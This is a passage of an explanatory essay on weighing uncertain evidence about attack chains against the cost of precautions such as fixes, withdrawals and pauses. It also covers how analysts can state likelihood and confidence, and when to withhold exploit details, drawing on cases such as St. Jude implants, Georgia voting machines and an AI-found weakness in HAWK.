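| Withdraw the product | $20 million | 20% | 40% |

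The probabilities that justify the fix and the withdrawal differ by a factor of 400, so no single standard of evidence suits both. Managers who required an end-to-end demonstration before doing anything would delay many cheap fixes that were clearly worthwhile. But if they withdrew products over any proof of concept, they would lose useful ones because of chains that hardly ever work.

The probability in the rule is the probability of the loss, so it has to include the chance that somebody tries the attack. If a chain works half the time but there is only a one in 1,000 chance that anyone tries it, the probability of the loss is 0.05 percent.

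A rough probability range is often enough to act on. An analyst who puts the probability somewhere between 1 and 10 percent can recommend the fix and advise against withdrawal without narrowing the range. Only the decision about monitoring depends on where in that range the probability falls, so better evidence would be worth gathering for that decision.

Suppose the choice is between withdrawing the product and doing nothing. The analyst gives the chain a 10 percent chance of working and assumes that someone will certainly use it if it works. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 million, and withdrawal costs $20 million. An end-to-end test costs $500,000 and gives a definite answer. If the company runs the test and withdraws the product only if the chain works, the expected cost is $500,000 plus 10 percent of $20 million, or $2.5 million, which makes testing easily the best choice.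 If a $50,000 fix were available, the test would be a waste of money, because it costs ten times as much. Real tests are less conclusive than this one, and an attacker may use the chain before the test is finished.

The rule works best when the same people pay for the action and suffer the loss. St. Jude would have paid for a recall of its implants, but patients would have suffered from an attack. In Georgia, the state would have to pay $15 million for the voting-machine update, while the harm from a stolen election would fall on voters, who value that harm differently. Two people could therefore agree about every step of the attack, and that the update would remove the risk, but still disagree about whether to update. Someone who valued the harm at $1.5 billion would want the update if the probability of an attack were above 1 percent, while someone who valued it at $150 million would want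 it only if the probability were above 10 percent.

### Very large losses

One objection is that the rule will justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. If the loss is $100 trillion, the $20 million withdrawal is worth its cost at any probability above one in 5 million. Nobody can tell just by thinking whether an unprecedented attack has a chance of one in 5 million or one in 5 billion, so whoever describes the worst disaster wins the argument. Yudkowsky called an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the loss of the money.

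A small probability needs support just as a large one does. When the NRC estimates a one in a million chance that a reactor incident will lead to core damage, it bases the figure on equipment failure records. Someone who says "one in a million" only because zero would sound overconfident has no comparable evidence.

Precautions also have drawbacks, and some create new dangers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them. Withholding the model might therefore leave open the flaw that causes the next disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the same objection to strict versions of the precautionary principle. If people must avoid every action that might cause great harm, they may have to avoid the precaution too. When there is no evidence for either disaster, we can't decide which one to prevent just by comparing how much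 harm each might do.

These replies are weaker where the evidence would be dangerous to collect. Researchers can't run an end-to-end test of a biological attack, so demanding strong evidence could mean waiting for a real one. Whether a decision can be undone matters a great deal in such cases. A company that pauses training by mistake can resume after a month and lose only that month, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It is reasonable to require less evidence for a pause than for a permanent ban, and stronger evidence of safety before an irreversible release.

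### Writing a claim that others can use

A decision-maker can apply the cost rule only if the analyst explains what lies behind the probability. An honest report on the museum's gold coin might contain the following:

| What to state | The coin |
|---|---|
| Evidence for each link | People have done something close to each of the four steps separately, mostly under easier conditions. Nobody has joined any two. |
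| Access assumed | The thief reaches the side door unseen, with tools and a trolley, but has no help from the staff. |
| Defences modelled | The lock, the sensor, the safe and the guard's usual rounds. Not a guard who changes his route, or the police. |
| Alternative routes | Bribing a guard, or coming in through the skylight. The analyst examined neither. |
| Likelihood | About a 24 percent chance that a thief who tries will succeed. No estimate of how many will try. |
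| Confidence | Low. Nobody has pushed a trolley past the sensor or opened the safe in the dark. |

Existing standards already require some of these entries. FIRST calls for a list of the separate flaws in a chain, TIBER-EU includes a record of leg-ups, and the Frontier Model Forum tells companies to state the skills, tools and resources they assume an attacker has. The Georgia dispute would have been easier to follow if MITRE had stated its assumption of strictly controlled access next to the word "infeasible" instead of in a footnote.

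Analysts often confuse the likelihood that an attack would succeed with their confidence in the evidence for that estimate. If one analyst guesses 24 percent and another finds that 48 of 200 rehearsals succeeded, both would reach the same decision under the cost rule. But one evening of rehearsals in a replica gallery could completely change the guess, while it would hardly change the estimate based on 200 rehearsals. To keep likelihood and confidence distinct, the US intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

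### Withholding details

A report with all this information could also help an attacker, especially if it explained how to get from one step to the next. FIRST therefore allows analysts to name only the general type of flaw that might complete a chain, so they can warn users without giving attackers the missing part. None of the entries about the coin explains how a thief could get past the sensor.

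However, secrecy makes a claim harder to check, as it did with the attacks on St. Jude's implants and with Anthropic's 2025 account of Chinese spies using Claude. Investors and patients had to wait more than four months for the FDA to confirm the main flaw in the implants.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by giving the full details to someone independent who can test them and publish a verdict. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness roughly a month or more before it told the public, consulted academics, and shared advance copies with the US government and industry. It could then publish everything, including the program, because nobody was relying on HAWK. It has asked what researchers should do if a model finds a similar weakness in a system people do rely on, and thinks universities, governments and industry will have to work out the answer together.

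For some attacks, outsiders can check the result without seeing the method. A sceptic could generate a HAWK-256 key, keep the secret part, and ask the researchers to recover it. If they returned the right key a few hours later, the sceptic would know that they could recover it, but not how. Similarly, the MD5 team's forged certificate showed that its attack worked before the team released its programs. This kind of check is possible only if the demonstration does no harm.

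A report that withholds details should state which details are missing, who has seen them and when they will be published. The delay is useful only if someone fixes the flaw in the meantime, because attackers may work out a method themselves, as Flame's makers did.

An independent checker needs enough access to test the disputed step. In Georgia, that step was getting into a county election office, which nobody had independently tested. A checker would have needed permission to try to enter the offices, and could have published the result without naming the counties that failed.
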